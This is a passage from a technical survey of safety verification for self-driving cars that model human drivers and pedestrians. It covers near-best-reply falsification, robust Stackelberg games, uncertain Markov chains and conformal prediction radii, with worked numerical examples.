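| brakes gently | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| brakes hard | 0.94 | 0.8 |
| holds speed | 0.92 | 0.1 |
| speeds up | 0.85 | −0.5 |

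A negative reward for the car means a collision. The car predicts gentle braking, expects a reward of 0.6 and crosses.

### From unknown rewards to near-best replies

The driver's true reward, R†, may differ from R_H. Sadigh and colleagues assume only that

|R_H(x, u_R, u_H) − R†(x, u_R, u_H)| < δ for every x, u_R and u_H

The assumption covers every source of error in the learned reward, including a feature the designers forgot, as long as the total effect stays below δ.

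The search keeps the robot's plan u_R* fixed. Among all replies that are optimal for some reward R† within this distance, it looks for the one that gives the robot the lowest reward. In this form, the problem involves infinitely many unknown functions. Theorem 1 of the paper replaces it with a search over actions alone:

minimise R_R(x, u_R*, u_H) over all u_H with R_H(x, u_R*, u_H) > R_H* − 2δ

where R_H* is the highest learned reward that any reply to this plan can have. The proof has to show that both searches allow the same replies. Since x and u_R* are fixed, we can write R_H(a) for the learned reward of a reply a. Let b be the predicted reply, so that R_H(b) = R_H*.

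Suppose first that a is optimal for some allowed R†. Then

R_H(a) > R†(a) − δ ≥ R†(b) − δ > R_H(b) − 2δ

The two outer inequalities hold because the rewards differ by less than δ, and the middle one holds because a is optimal under R†. The learned reward of a is therefore within 2δ of the best.

For the other direction, take any reply a with R_H(a) > R_H* − 2δ. We need an allowed reward that makes a optimal. Sadigh and colleagues construct one by raising a and lowering everything else:

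R†(a) = R_H(a) + δ

R†(c) = R_H(c) − δ for every other reply c

Then R†(a) > R_H* − δ, while R†(c) is at most R_H* − δ. So a is optimal under R†.

This construction has a small flaw, because R† lies exactly δ away from R_H and the assumption requires less than δ. It can be fixed because the inequality in the theorem is strict. Let s = R_H* − R_H(a) be the shortfall of a, which is less than 2δ. We can then replace δ in the construction with any δ′ strictly between s/2 and δ. This gives R†(a) = R_H* − s + δ′, which is more than R_H* − δ′ because 2δ′ is more than s. The reply a therefore remains optimal, and R† is now less than δ away from R_H.

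At the intersection, holding speed has a shortfall of 0.08. If δ is 0.05, we can choose δ′ = 0.045. The constructed reward is then 0.965 for holding speed and 0.955 for braking gently, so a driver with this reward holds speed.

With δ = 0.05, the car has to consider every reply with a learned reward above 0.90, which excludes only speeding up. The worst remaining reply is holding speed, which does not cause a collision. With δ = 0.08, the cutoff falls to 0.84 and the search finds the collision. The failure threshold is δ = 0.075, half the shortfall of the colliding reply. If several replies lead to a collision, the one with the smallest shortfall determines the threshold.

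The theorem turns an error in the goal into an error bound W on the person's actions. It needs no Lipschitz constant, because it does not require similar rewards to produce similar behaviour. A completely different reply can enter W once δ exceeds half its shortfall. The bound depends on the robot's plan, so it has to be recalculated when the plan changes.

### Estimating δ from comparisons

Nobody can measure a driver's reward directly, so Sadigh and colleagues show a person two trajectories, A and B, and ask which one they prefer. Let d be the true reward of a trajectory minus its learned reward. A person who answers according to their true reward chooses A if

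R_H(A) + d_A > R_H(B) + d_B

Let r = R_H(B) − R_H(A), the amount by which the learned reward favours B over A, and let χ = d_A − d_B. The person then chooses A if χ > r and B if χ < r. We learn from an answer only whether χ is above or below r.

To combine many answers, Sadigh and colleagues treat the values of χ as independent draws from one unknown distribution. They sort the M queries so that r₁ < r₂ < … < r_M and let pᵢ be the probability that χ is below rᵢ. The likelihood of the answers is then the product of

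- pᵢ for every query answered B, and
- 1 − pᵢ for every query answered A.

The estimate is the set of probabilities that maximises this product, subject to 0 ≤ p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_M ≤ 1. The probabilities can't decrease along the sequence because χ is at least as likely to be below a larger number as below a smaller one.

If the order did not matter, every pᵢ would be 0 or 1. The order forces some neighbouring queries to share a value. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero shows that the best shared value is the fraction of B answers in the group.

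We can find the groups by drawing a path. We start at the origin and go through the queries in order, moving one step right for each A and one step up for each B. We then draw the lower part of the path's convex hull, which is the shape a string would take if pulled tight underneath the path. Each straight piece of the hull is one group, and its p is the fraction of the group's steps that go up. If the path dipped below one of these pieces, we could raise the likelihood by lowering p before the dip and raising it afterwards. Sorting the queries takes time proportional to M log M, and the rest takes linear time.

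Eight made-up answers show how this works:

| r | Answer | Path reaches | Estimated probability that χ < r |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | A | (1, 0) | 0 |
| −0.20 | B | (1, 1) | 1/3 |
| −0.10 | A | (2, 1) | 1/3 |
| −0.05 | A | (3, 1) | 1/3 |
| 0.05 | B | (3, 2) | 1/2 |
| 0.10 | A | (4, 2) | 1/2 |
| 0.20 | B | (4, 3) | 1 |
| 0.30 | B | (4, 4) | 1 |

The string runs from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (3, 1) and (4, 2) to (4, 4). The person disagreed with the learned reward twice, at r = −0.20 and r = 0.10.

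The last step is to choose δ so that |χ| rarely exceeds 2δ. With δ = 0.1, the estimated chance that χ is below −0.2 is one third and the chance that it is above 0.2 is zero, so the bound fails to cover a third of all pairs. With δ = 0.15, the estimated chance of an error outside the bound is zero, but eight answers are clearly too few to rely on. This estimate depends on one answer at the low end and two at the high end. The estimated distribution is also lopsided, although the true one must be symmetric because swapping the labels A and B reverses the sign of χ.

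The proof can use χ directly because it only compares two replies. It still works if the learned *difference* between any two rewards is off by at most 2δ. To find the distribution of a single error d, Sadigh and colleagues also have to assume that d is symmetric. The moment-generating function of χ is then the square of that of d. For example, if d is normally distributed, its standard deviation is that of χ divided by √2.

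The method assumes that every answer is correct. If the person misjudges a video, the calculation counts this as an error in the learned reward. More seriously, people may not drive the way they say they prefer. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge this, but consider stated preferences a reasonable estimate for falsification.

### Two simulated encounters

Sadigh and colleagues tested the search in a driving simulator with one self-driving car and one human-driven car. The simulator models each car as a point with a heading and a speed, which change as the car steers and accelerates. In both scenarios, the cars pass safely if the driver follows the learned reward exactly. A general-purpose optimiser, Ipopt, searched for worse replies by the driver, taking a quarter of a second on average.

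| | Lane change | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier but still safe | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.015 |
| Collision | δ = 0.15 | δ = 0.05 |
| Failure threshold | δ = 0.11 | δ = 0.025 |
| Implied shortfall of the colliding reply | 0.22 | 0.05 |

The last row follows from the theorem. Under the learned reward, a collision course at the intersection scores only 0.05 below the best reply, so a small error is enough to make the collision course optimal.

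To find out whether errors of this size are realistic, Sadigh and colleagues collected 100 comparisons and chose δ = 0.1. With this value, the intersection fails and the lane change passes, though the lane change would also have failed if δ had been just over 10 per cent larger.

The paper does not make clear how much confidence δ = 0.1 deserves. It gives a "confidence level of ε = 0.74", but a few paragraphs earlier it uses ε for the tolerated error and 1 − ε for the confidence level, so the figure could mean 74 per cent confidence or only 26 per cent. Sadigh's dissertation has the same wording.

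Even 74 per cent would be low for a safety claim, because about a quarter of trajectory pairs would have an error in their reward difference larger than 2δ. The percentage also applies to single pairs, while the theorem requires the bound to hold between the predicted reply and every alternative. If the errors for ten alternatives were independent, the chance that all ten lay within the bound would be 0.74¹⁰, or about 5 per cent. Errors for similar trajectories are probably related, so the real figure could be much higher, but the comparisons do not measure it.

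### Why a passed check is not a proof

Ipopt improves a candidate step by step until no small change helps. It can therefore stop at a reply that is worse for the robot than its neighbours but not the worst overall. The intersection results suggest that this happened. A larger δ allows more replies, so the robot's true worst-case reward can only fall or stay the same as δ grows. But the plotted curve has bumps, which Sadigh and colleagues attribute to local optima. Wherever the curve rises, the solver must have missed a reply it had found at a smaller δ.

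Any collision the solver finds is a real counterexample within the model. But the solver may miss a collision at a smaller δ, so the reported thresholds may be too high. Restarting the search from many points would make a miss less likely but would not rule one out. Proving that no such collision exists would require sound bounds on both rewards over whole boxes of replies, like those α,β-CROWN computes for neural networks.

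The same weakness is harmless when the solver computes R_H*. If the solver misses the driver's best reply, it underestimates R_H*. The cutoff is then too low, so the search covers more replies than necessary.

Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne (2020) show in *Complexity of near-optimal robust versions of multilevel optimization problems* that finding the worst near-best reply to a fixed decision takes polynomial time in certain convex problems but is NP-hard in general. The driving case would fall in the polynomial-time class only if the human's reward were concave in the human's actions and the robot's reward were convex in them. It does not, because the collision penalty in the experiments is a Gaussian hump around the other car, which is neither convex nor concave.

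Keeping the robot's plan fixed can cause both false alarms and missed crashes. The real controller replans after every step, so if the driver speeds up at the intersection, the car may detect this in time and stop, making the predicted collision a false alarm. But a passed check covers only one starting state, one plan and one short horizon. A driver could give a near-best reply in each of several horizons and still bring the cars into a position from which the next plan can't avoid a crash. To cover replanning, the search would have to simulate the controller at every step and recompute the set of near-best replies each time.

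Like any value of δ, the thresholds are meaningful only on a fixed reward scale. They also depend on the length of the horizon, because R_H is a sum over time steps. An error of 0.01 per step can add up to 0.05 over five steps and 0.2 over twenty. The ratio of the failure threshold to the estimated δ avoids this problem if both use the same reward and horizon. The ratio is 1.1 for the lane change and 0.25 for the intersection, and any ratio below 1 fails.

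Maximum-entropy estimation fixes the scale of the reward, since it makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to exp(R_H). On that scale, the colliding reply in the lane change would be exp(−0.22), or 80 per cent, as probable as the best one. At the intersection, it would be 95 per cent as probable. Real drivers avoid crashes more strongly than that, so either Sadigh and colleagues rescaled the reward after fitting it, or their fitted model assigns similar probabilities to safe trajectories and collisions.

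Another objection is that the assumption allows a person whose reward differs sharply between nearly identical trajectories. The reward constructed in the proof adds δ to one exact trajectory and subtracts δ from all others, however similar. Hong and colleagues considered such spikes unrealistic in their own negative result, and allowing them here makes the check conservative.

One remedy would be to assume that the error in the learned reward changes by at most L for each unit of change in the driver's actions. A reply can then be optimal only if the learned reward is no steeper than L around it, because otherwise a nearby reply would have a higher true reward. With L = 0.05 per m/s², a braking level where the learned reward changes by 0.1 per m/s² could not be optimal for any driver. Replies at the driver's physical limits are an exception, since the better nearby reply may be impossible.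 However, this remedy adds another unknown constant, L, to estimate.

Restricting R† to weighted sums of known features would also remove the spikes, but the analysis would no longer cover forgotten features. Sadigh writes that falsification is not enough to design safe controllers, and she spends the second half of her dissertation constructing controllers from formal specifications.

### Choosing a plan for near-best replies

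Testing a finished plan does not show whether another plan would have been safer. Game theorists study this question in Stackelberg games, where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and replies. Here the leader is the self-driving car and the follower is the human driver. In the usual solution, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower picks a best reply and breaks ties in the leader's favour, much as the car's planner assumes the driver will.

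Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, let the follower choose any reply whose value is less than η below the best. The leader then maximises its reward under the worst of these replies:

maximise over x the minimum of R_leader(x, j) over all near-best replies j to x

With η = 2δ, the inner minimum is the search from Theorem 1. At δ = 0.05, crossing the intersection guarantees the car a reward of only 0.1, because the driver may hold speed, while waiting guarantees 0.3. A leader who follows this rule therefore waits, even though the plan to cross would pass a check for collisions.

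This approach also covers people who make mistakes. Suppose the true reward lies within δ of the learned one, and the person picks a reply whose true reward is less than η below the best available. By the same inequalities as before, the reply is within 2δ + η of the best under the learned reward. Gan and colleagues prove a result of the same form for a leader who has only estimates of the follower's payoffs.

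This approach also covers noisy rationality approximately, because a noisily rational person with a high enough β will very probably choose a near-best reply. If a person with β = 100 has four possible replies, the chance that they choose one at least 0.1 below the best is at most 3 · exp(−10), or 0.014 per cent. At β = 10 the same formula gives more than 1, so the bound is useless. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023) uses a similar definition, in which a person picks a near-best action with high probability, and notes that it includes this kind of noise.

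Whether the definition says "less than η" or "at most η" determines whether a solution exists. Gan and colleagues give an example in which the leader receives 1 if the follower cooperates and 0 otherwise. Under the leader's favourite action, refusing lowers the follower's payoff by exactly η. With "at most η", the follower may therefore refuse, so the leader has to make the loss from refusing slightly larger by sometimes playing another action, which earns the leader nothing. The leader does better with a smaller probability of playing that action, but at zero the follower may refuse, so no strategy is best. With "less than η", the leader can always play the favourite action, and Gan and colleagues prove that a solution always exists in games with finitely many actions.

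They also bound how much the leader loses by being robust. Let Δ be the largest margin such that, for every reply, the leader has some strategy that makes that reply better for the follower than all others by at least Δ. With payoffs between 0 and 1, and η below Δ, the robust leader loses at most η/Δ compared with a leader facing a perfect follower. The leader achieves this by mixing its usual strategy with a share, η/Δ, of the strategy that makes the desired reply most attractive. The desired reply then beats every other by at least η. If Δ is 0.5 and η is 0.05, the loss is at most 0.1.

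So although the follower's behaviour can jump, the value the leader can guarantee changes gradually while η is well below Δ. This result relies on the leader being able to randomise before the follower replies. It suits a security patrol, where an attacker may know how often guards check each gate but not where they are today. On the road, however, the other driver sees what the car actually does. A car could try to make yielding more attractive by moving earlier or more clearly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a plan exists.

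A strategy designed for a perfect follower can be a poor choice when the follower is only nearly perfect. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which both this strategy and one designed for a follower who may do anything earn at least 0.25 less than the robust strategy. Verifying either strategy would not reveal that a better one exists.

An ordinary strong Stackelberg equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time, but approximating the robust one to within 1/(2n), where n is the number of possible replies, is NP-hard. For a fixed accuracy ε, Gan and colleagues give an algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. The algorithm searches around each strategy on a grid. With ten leader actions, 100 replies and ε = 0.1, this grid has about 2 × 10¹⁶ points. Gan and colleagues left open whether a polynomial-time method exists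 for every fixed accuracy.

If the payoffs are unknown, the leader can estimate them by sampling every combination of actions. The number of samples grows with 1/ε², where ε is now the error in the estimates. For ten actions on each side, an error of 0.05 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, their formula requires about 2,000 samples per combination, or 200,000 in total. Each sample has to give the follower's payoff as a number, though the number can be noisy. Software agents in a simulator can provide this but drivers cannot, so Sadigh and colleagues have to rely on comparisons.

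### Related results on near-best replies

*Near-optimal robust bilevel optimization* (Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne, 2019) makes the leader's constraints, rather than its reward, robust by requiring them to hold for every near-best reply from the follower. In the paper's example, the leader chooses x ≥ 0 and wants it as small as possible, but needs y to be at least 1 − x/10. The follower chooses y and wants it as large as possible, up to a limit of 1 + x/10. If the follower replies perfectly, the leader can choose x = 0, since y is then exactly 1. If the follower may fall short by up to 0.1, x = 0 no longer works, because y can be as low as 0.9. The leader then has to choose x = 0.5, where the worst near-best reply is 0.95, exactly the required minimum.

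They also define a radius, the largest tolerance at which at least one decision still satisfies the constraints. Sadigh and colleagues' failure threshold is the analogous quantity for a single fixed plan. At the intersection, crossing fails once δ exceeds 0.075, but the radius is infinite because waiting never leads to a collision.

Similar difficulties arise when the leader influences the follower through information. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) describes a seller who knows which apples are good. One third are good, and a buyer gains 1 from a good apple and loses 1 from a bad one. If the seller recommends all the good apples and 49.9 per cent of the bad ones, buying a recommended apple is barely worthwhile, and the seller sells about two thirds of the apples. If a good apple is worth only 0.98 to the buyer, the seller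 sells nothing with the same recommendations. Yang and Zhang find efficient algorithms that allow for near-best choices when the number of possible actions or possible situations is small. In general, no exact polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP.

Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, show that such knife-edge solutions are typical of games in which the leader gains by randomising. They prove that if all payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the leader's best strategy is, with probability one, either a single action or an unstable mixture, one to which the follower has another, equally good reply that is worse for the leader. They recommend robust strategies for such cases, but note that the available methods do not scale.

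These results involve a single follower, but a car in traffic faces several drivers, who also respond to one another. Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, study a leader with several followers and assume that the followers settle into the approximate Nash equilibrium that is worst for the leader. They reduce this problem to a zero-sum game in continuous time, but their method for solving that game requires technical conditions that the original problem does not meet, so a complete solution remains open.

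## Estimating human behaviour as probabilities

A drawback of both worst-case limits and the search over near-best replies is that they reject a plan if a single allowed reply ends in a collision, even if only one driver in a million would choose it. An analyst who knows how often people choose each reply can check a weaker property, that collisions are rare. The guarantee then depends on estimated frequencies, so the error bound has to cover the errors in those estimates.

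### A Markov chain with uncertain probabilities

A Markov chain is a set of states with probabilities for moving from each state to the next. Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues modelled drivers with such chains in *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior* (2014), but gave each state a set of possible probabilities instead of a single estimate. They call the result a convex Markov chain because each set contains every mixture of its members. The sets serve as the error bound W.

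The simplest kind of set gives each probability an interval. If the probability estimated from the recordings is p, the true value may lie anywhere from c·p to (2 − c)·p, where the analyst chooses c between 0 and 1. At c = 0.8, the true value may be up to 20 per cent above or below the estimate.

Suppose a driver is in the lane, drifting out of it or off the road, and each step takes 1.2 seconds. The recordings give these probabilities for the next state:

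| Present state | In the lane | Drifting | Off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the lane | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Drifting | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

A car that leaves the road stays off it. The property to check is that a driver who starts in the lane leaves the road within three steps with a probability of at most 5 per cent. In probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a temporal logic with limits on probabilities, this is

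P≤0.05 [ true U≤3 off ]

where U≤3 means "until, within three steps".

The calculation runs backwards from the last step. Let A be the probability of leaving the road for a driver in the lane, and D the probability for a driver who is drifting. With one step left, A is 0 and D is 0.20. Each additional step gives

new A = 0.90 · A + 0.10 · D

new D = 0.50 · A + 0.30 · D + 0.20

With three steps, A is 0.044, so the property holds for the estimated probabilities.

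To find the worst member of the set, the analyst assigns as much probability as the intervals allow to the most dangerous next state, then to the next most dangerous, and leaves the rest for the safest. At c = 0.8, this gives a drifting driver a probability of 0.24 of going off the road, 0.36 of continuing to drift and 0.40 of returning to the lane. A driver in the lane starts to drift with probability 0.12.

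| Steps left | In the lane, estimate | Drifting, estimate | In the lane, worst case | Drifting, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20.0% | 0 | 24.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 26.0% | 2.9% | 32.6% |
| 3 | 4.4% | 28.8% | 6.5% | 36.9% |

The worst case is 6.5 per cent, so the property fails. Errors of 20 per cent in individual steps raise the result by almost half.

*Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties* (Puggelli, Li and colleagues, 2013) showed that this kind of calculation remains feasible for large models. An adversary can pick a new member of the set every time the chain visits a state, but its choice in one state must not restrict its choice in another. The program can then solve a small convex problem for each state separately. Computing time is polynomial in the size of the model and proportional to the number of steps in the property.

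### Three drivers in a simulator

To estimate the probabilities, Sadigh and her colleagues had several people drive four courses in a car simulator at about 60 miles per hour, which produced over an hour of training data. A phone app prompted the drivers to answer calls or send texts, and a Kinect camera tracked their arms. The program recorded the steering angle every 30 milliseconds. It sorted the recordings into 50 groups by what lay ahead on the road in the next four seconds, then split each group into three by the driver's posture in the previous two seconds.

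Each of the 150 groups contained examples of what the driver did in the following 1.2 seconds. A simple model of the car turned these into paths, and the share of paths that ended in each lane or off the road gave the transition probabilities. The program then linked groups into a chain for a stretch of road with a right turn and a left turn, once with an obstacle before the first turn and once without.

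In Sadigh and colleagues' results for three drivers, the maximum probability of leaving the road was higher when the drivers were distracted, and higher for all three when there was an obstacle. The model also reflected individual habits, such as one driver often ending up in the left lane and another rarely braking.

They compared intervals with a second kind of set, which contains every distribution that makes the recorded counts nearly as probable as the best-fitting distribution does. They consider the results without any set too optimistic for judging danger. The intervals gave much more pessimistic results, and the results from the second kind of set fell in between.

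In the paper, a "95 per cent confidence level" allows each interval only 5 per cent in either direction, and a level of 100 per cent means no uncertainty at all. In statistics, a 95 per cent region is large enough to contain the true probabilities in 95 per cent of samples. For the second kind of set, the paper's formula at 95 per cent gives a region that would contain them in only about 5 per cent of samples. The worst cases in the study are therefore much less cautious than the label suggests.

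The intervals also do not depend on the amount of data. Two departures from the road in 10 recordings give the same interval as 200 in 1,000. If a driver never left the road from some state, the estimate and the whole interval are zero. Puggelli and colleagues' algorithm similarly requires each transition to be possible under every member of a set or under none. A dangerous action that does not appear in the recordings is then impossible in the model.

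The Markov assumption can fail too. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (2017), which Driggs-Campbell co-wrote, lists it among the many assumptions that stochastic models make about people. In the three-state example, a driver who has just drifted and recovered is as likely to drift again as one who has driven perfectly for an hour. Adding attention to the state helps, but in the 2014 model a driver stays either attentive or distracted for the whole manoeuvre.

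The proof also covers only the driver. Sadigh and her colleagues did not connect the model to a controller, leaving that for future work, so their results do not show how drivers respond to another car's plan. Researchers have since improved both the verification and the driver modelling. Badings (2025) verifies Markov models with uncertain parameters by sampling the parameters. *Data is All You Need* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a Markov chain to predict how drivers follow other cars.

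### How rare is rare enough

Suppose a guarantee allows a failure rate of ε in every ten seconds of driving. At ε = 0.001, a car may violate it about once every three hours. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, put the rate for human drivers below 10⁻⁷. They argue that autonomous cars need 10⁻⁸, which is one violation in about 32 years of non-stop driving. The lowest rates they could find in earlier work were far higher:

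| Model of human behaviour | Lowest failure rate |
|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.001 |
| Model of motion with normally distributed noise | 0.001 |
| Noisy rationality | 0.01 |
| Markov chains, including the 2014 driver study | 0.01 |
| Region around all sampled trajectories (scenario optimisation) | 0.01 |
| Region around a chosen share of trajectories (quantile regression) | 0.05 |
| Neural network that also estimates its own uncertainty | 0.05 |

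They then tested whether such models could support lower rates, using highD, a collection of car trajectories that drones recorded above German motorways. They made the task easier than it would be on the road. Every test trajectory had close matches in the training data, so none of the test situations were unfamiliar. They also gave the models the lane each driver would end up in, and counted only errors within the first two seconds, since a real car would make a new plan after that.

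The best-fitting normal distribution was acceptable for failure rates of 0.01 or more. Below that, it was badly wrong, and mixtures of up to four normal distributions were no better. Cheng and colleagues report that the learned models often misjudged the probability of rare events by several orders of magnitude.

Suppose, for example, that 999 drivers in 1,000 stray sideways with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, while one in 1,000 swerves with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres. The best-fitting normal distribution has a standard deviation of 0.205 metres. It predicts that 4.6 per cent of drivers stray by more than two standard deviations, close to the true figure of 4.1 per cent. It also predicts that 6 drivers in 10 million stray by more than five standard deviations, or about a metre, but the true figure is about 5 in 10,000, which is more than 800 times as many.

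The evidence against noisy rationality is weaker. Cheng and colleagues assume that a driver's reward depends only on the distance from a best-fitting trajectory, which turns the model into a normal distribution. A reward with more features would give a differently shaped distribution, which might fit better or worse.

Quantile regression needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it needs data beyond the boundary it estimates. The lowest failure rate at which it was accurate fell in inverse proportion to the amount of data. If that trend continued down to a failure rate of 10⁻⁸, the method would need data from trillions of kilometres of driving. All the cars and lorries in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018.

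This extrapolates a long way from a small range of data, but a few thousand recordings are too few to measure how often a one-in-100-million event occurs. Cheng and colleagues also cite a theorem from learning theory showing that the amount of data needed grows at least in proportion to 1/ε. The theorem concerns the worst-case distribution, so knowing more about drivers could reduce the amount needed.

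The human figure counts safety violations such as crashes, while a model fails whenever a driver leaves the predicted region, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Most such failures do not end in a crash, because the driver may move away from the car or the car may react in time. A car could therefore be as safe as a human driver even if its model failed far more often than 10⁻⁷, but the guarantee would not show it.

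Cheng and colleagues suggest combining learned predictions with rules that everyone must obey. For example, a driver may not pretend to yield to a merging car and then speed up to hit it. As with the limits in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the proof then depends on people following the rules.

### A radius from recorded errors

Conformal prediction also works without assuming a shape for the distribution, and it turns recorded prediction errors directly into a safety distance. Suppose a program predicts that a pedestrian will be at position ŷ(t) at time t, and the pedestrian is actually at y(t). The score of an encounter is its largest prediction error:

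s = max over t of |y(t) − ŷ(t)|

An engineer records N encounters, called the calibration data, and sorts their scores. If the next encounter comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. The probability that it is no larger than the k-th smallest recorded score is therefore at least k/(N + 1). For a failure rate of ε, the engineer takes

k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

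and uses the k-th smallest score as the radius r. This is the reasoning by which the next pilot had a one in eleven chance of being slower than ten measured ones.

Suppose nine encounters have scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.4 metres. For ε = 0.2, k is 8 and the radius is 1.0 metre. For ε = 0.1, k is 9 and the radius is 1.4 metres. For ε = 0.05, k would be 10, but there are only nine scores. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) defines the radius as infinite in that case. A finite radius for ε = 10⁻⁸ requires at least 99,999,999 recorded encounters.

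The planner then keeps the car away from a tube of radius r around the predicted path. If the car must stay at least 0.8 metres from the pedestrian and r is 1.0 metre, it must stay at least 1.8 metres from each predicted position at the corresponding time. The guarantee covers the whole encounter because the score is the largest error during that encounter, whereas the percentages in the taxiing example apply to single camera images.

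The failure rate is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, and a particular set may be unlucky. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, allow for this by replacing ε with the smaller number

ε − √( ln(1/β) / (2N) )

where β is the accepted chance that the sample is misleading, as in the rollout test for learned safe sets. With 1,000 encounters, ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the result is 0.061. The radius is then the 940th smallest score instead of the 901st.

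### People react to the new plan

The ranking argument requires the new encounter to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning their order must not matter. Pedestrians who react to the car break this condition, because a new radius changes the car's plan and the recorded pedestrians were reacting to the old plan.

In one of their simulations, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues have a pedestrian walk at 0.5 m/s and back away from the car at 1/(1 + d²) m/s, where d is the distance between them in metres. The prediction program does not account for this retreat. When the car is 3 metres away, the pedestrian retreats at 0.1 m/s, so after one second the prediction is off by about 0.1 metres. If the planner uses this error as the tube's radius, the car may pass within 0.9 metres of the pedestrian. At that distance the pedestrian retreats at 0.55 m/s and leaves the tube in a fifth of a second.

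New calibration data would give a larger radius, but the larger radius would change the plan again, and with it the pedestrian's behaviour.

Shifts that do not depend on the car's plan are easier to handle. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, consider shifts that depend on an observable quantity such as traffic density. They train a generative model on recorded behaviour, use it to produce artificial calibration data for the density the car currently observes, and enlarge the radius to allow for errors in the model. This works because the car can observe the density before it plans.

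### Enlarging the radius in advance

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead assume a limit on how much people react. They assume that a small change in the car's plan changes a person's path by at most a fixed multiple of that change, and that the plan changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in radius. The product of the two multiples is κ, so changing the radius by one metre shifts the person's path by at most κ metres.

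Let r be the radius now in use and q the radius computed from encounters under the present plan. The next radius r' must cover q plus the largest reaction to the change:

r' ≥ q + κ · |r' − r|

If q is no larger than r, the smallest solution is

r' = (q + κr) / (1 + κ)

For r = 2 m, q = 1 m and κ = 0.25, the new radius is 1.5/1.25 = 1.2 metres. The radius shrinks by 0.8 metres, so the person may move by up to 0.25 · 0.8 = 0.2 metres. Adding this to q gives 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2 metres, exactly the new radius. If new recordings under the new plan again give q = 1 m, the next radius is 1.04 metres and the one after that is 1.008 metres.

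If q is larger than r, the solution is

r' = (q − κr) / (1 − κ)

which requires κ to be below 1. For r = 1 m, q = 1.5 m and κ = 0.25, the new radius is 1.67 metres.

The car is therefore meant to be safe after every update, not only once the radius has settled. But each update has its own chance β of relying on a misleading sample. At β = 0.05, these chances can add up to 50 per cent over ten updates.

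The method also needs a safe initial radius. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest one large enough for any plan the car might follow, which again relies on worst-case limits on people's movement. In a crowd, that radius may leave the car with no plan, and the method then cannot collect the data it needs to shrink the radius.

### Tests with simulated pedestrians and quadcopters

In the simulation with the retreating pedestrian, the target was for at least 90 per cent of the pedestrian's paths to stay within the tube. Each update used 1,000 new encounters. The repaired method met the target throughout, and the radius settled after a few updates. In the paper's 2026 revision, the share of paths within the tube fell to nearly zero when the radius was calibrated only once.

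This is strong evidence that one calibration is not enough when people react. It is weaker evidence about collisions, because Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues report no collision rate for one-time calibration. A pedestrian who leaves the tube by backing away from the car is in less danger than the prediction implied. A more demanding test would include people who step towards the car, such as a pedestrian who sees it slow down and decides to cross.

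The theory guarantees that the radius converges if κ is below one third. Let the error be the distance between the present radius and the one at which the process would settle. Apart from sampling errors, an update that enlarges the radius multiplies the error by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), and one that shrinks the radius by at most 2κ/(1 + κ):

| κ | When the radius grows | When the radius shrinks |
|---|---|---|
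| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

Only the growing updates need the limit of one third. In a second simulation, with quadcopters, κ was 0.6. The convergence theorem therefore did not apply, but the guarantee after each update requires only that κ be below 1. Every update rule tested was safe in all runs, so the experiment does not show that the repair was necessary there.

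The value of κ is uncertain. In the first version of the pedestrian study, κ sometimes exceeded 1, and the experimenters estimated it during the run and treated it as a tuning parameter. When the person's sensitivity is derived from the equations of motion, the calculated value grows exponentially with the length of the plan. If each step can enlarge a difference by 10 per cent, the effects of 50 steps add up to a factor of 1,164, compared with 50 if differences do not grow. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest instead measuring how strongly people react at several radii, but this lowers the confidence in the result and requires more encounters.

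The assumption of smooth reactions is the biggest obstacle to using the method with real people. A tiny change in the plan can turn a pedestrian who waits into one who crosses, as with the driver who switches between yielding and going first, and no finite κ covers such a jump. The simulated pedestrian never makes this kind of choice, because its retreat speed varies smoothly with distance.

The plan is also a fixed sequence of actions, so the car does not respond to the pedestrian during an encounter. The 1,000 simulated encounters all start from the same positions, which would be hard to arrange on a public road.

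### Recalibrating until the radius settles

Binny and Dixit use a simpler method that adds no margin for people's reactions. The car drives with the present radius, the program computes q from the new encounters, and the next radius is a weighted average:

r' = (1 − γ) · r + γ · q

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ = 1/(1 + κ), this is the same as the repaired update for a shrinking radius. At γ = 0.8, which Binny and Dixit use in one experiment, it also turns r = 2 m and q = 1 m into 1.2 metres.

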